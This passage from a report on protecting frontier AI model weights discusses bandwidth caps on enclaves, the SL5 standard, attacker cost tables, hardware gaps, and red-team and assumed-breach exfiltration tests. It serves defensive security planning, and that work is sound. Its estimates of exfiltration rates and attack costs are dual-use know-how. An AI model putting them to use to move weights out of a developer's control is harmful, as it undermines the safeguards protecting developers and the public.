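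The standard also calls for hardware that physically caps how fast data can leave an enclave, which slows a theft even if nobody notices it. At 1 gigabyte a day, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take about five and a half years. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need 500 days, and by then the developer would probably have a better model.

The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave, as the standard acknowledges. This is more likely for a model that a company uses internally than for a popular product. Suppose a product gives 100 million answers a day of about 4.5 kilobytes each, or 450 gigabytes in all. A cap that allowed this traffic would also let 2 terabytes of weights out in under five days if a thief could use the full allowance. The developer would then have to inspect the outgoing data as well as limit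 its volume. Brundage suggests allowing only approved kinds of questions and answers through, up to a daily limit.

The SL5 standard is mainly meant for a company whose models do AI research internally, on a network with no connection to the internet. Thiergart has asked whether a company could run models for customers at all under SL5. So the strongest version of these measures may not be available for the products that earn developers most of their money.

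Suppose, in the worked example, that such measures add $7 million to every route because any thief needs more time or a second accomplice.

| Defence | Attackers stopped | Strongest attacker's choice | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Supplier | $0.1 million |
| Closing supplier and phishing | $1 million | Agent | $8 million |
| Measures on every route | $1 million and $6 million | Supplier | $7.1 million |
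| Both | $1 million and $6 million | Agent | $15 million |

Measures on every route stop the middle attacker, but closing only the two cheapest routes does not. These measures also work against a $100,000 gateway exploit and would raise its full cost from $0.2 million to $7.2 million. Even combined, the two defences don't stop the strongest attacker, but they make it spend almost twice as much as it would if only the two cheapest routes were closed.

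These measures protect less against altered hardware. Chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, and the standard says current AI chips don't yet have all the protections it requires. For example, chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security claims. Brundage also wrote that the relevant chip features did not yet work at the scale of production models. His argument that the costs are bearable therefore depends partly on hardware that still has to be built. The standard gives the need to build it as the reason for starting now.

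### What developers say about state attackers

Most of the claims described earlier do not cover state attackers. Google DeepMind's is for SL2, and xAI's covers only thieves who don't work for a state.

Brundage divided companies into those that admitted they could not yet stop capable states but were working towards it, and those that did not aspire to do so. He did not name the companies in either group, and their plans may have changed since. The SL5 standard's acknowledgements show that senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the work. But the standard says that being listed there doesn't necessarily mean endorsement, and taking part doesn't commit a company to building anything.

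A useful policy would name the class of attacker it covers, the assets it protects and the date by which the protection should work. A policy that says only "We protect our weights against sophisticated attackers" could describe a company at SL3 or one at SL5.

### What to judge defences by

Tests can give better evidence than an incident log because the developer knows that an attack took place.

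A developer can hire a red team, a group of specialists, to attack it on a stated budget. If the team succeeds, the amount it spent is an upper limit on what that route costs. Hacktron's unplanned test of OpenAI showed that three people could reach the company's code for roughly $93,000, which is better evidence about that route than years without a reported theft.

Failed attempts are also informative if enough teams try. If an operation of a given size had a 30% chance of success, five independent teams would all fail about 17% of the time, and ten teams about 3%. The result applies only to attackers with similar money and methods, so a developer should publish the budget, the time allowed and the methods it ruled out. For example, a hired team can't lawfully threaten an employee's family or tap a foreign telephone network.

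An assumed-breach test avoids part of this problem by giving the testers their first foothold. They might start with a researcher's login, control of a supplier's software or a server that a zero-day could have opened, and try to copy out a dummy file as large as the weights. The chance of theft is

chance of getting in × chance of copying the weights out once inside

The test measures the second factor, so the developer doesn't have to know which exploits a state has in reserve. If testers got the file out in one of 20 attempts, the best estimate of an attacker's chance of doing the same would be 5%, even if the attacker always gets in. With so few attempts, the true figure could be above 20%. The estimate holds only for the starting points tested, which should include an insider's direct access to the weights.

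The SL5 standard requires regular tests of this kind, called exfiltration tests, but lets each organisation decide how often to run them. Brundage also wants repeated, well-funded penetration tests of the protections around model weights.

Government testers could add methods that private firms don't know or may not use. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compare four ways of organising oversight of developers in the United States:

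| Approach | Security achieved | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by law | High | Inspections and government penetration tests |
| Approval for federal use | Medium | Outside audits and regular scans |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Outside audits and regular scans |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Varies, with optional government tests |

They expect legal standards to burden companies the most, but also to be the most likely to protect against states. Their ratings are judgements based on interviews and on seven existing security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Even government testers might not use the best available methods against a developer, since an intelligence service could refuse to risk a valuable exploit in a test.

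Mitch and colleagues also recommend that government and industry share intelligence. An intelligence service that has intercepted a foreign agency's plans may know about an operation that left nothing in the developer's logs, as Western officials reportedly did when they warned Twitter about one of its engineers. A developer could use such a warning to choose the starting points for its next assumed-breach test. It shouldn't be reassured by a lack of warnings, because the service may have missed the operation or be protecting its source.
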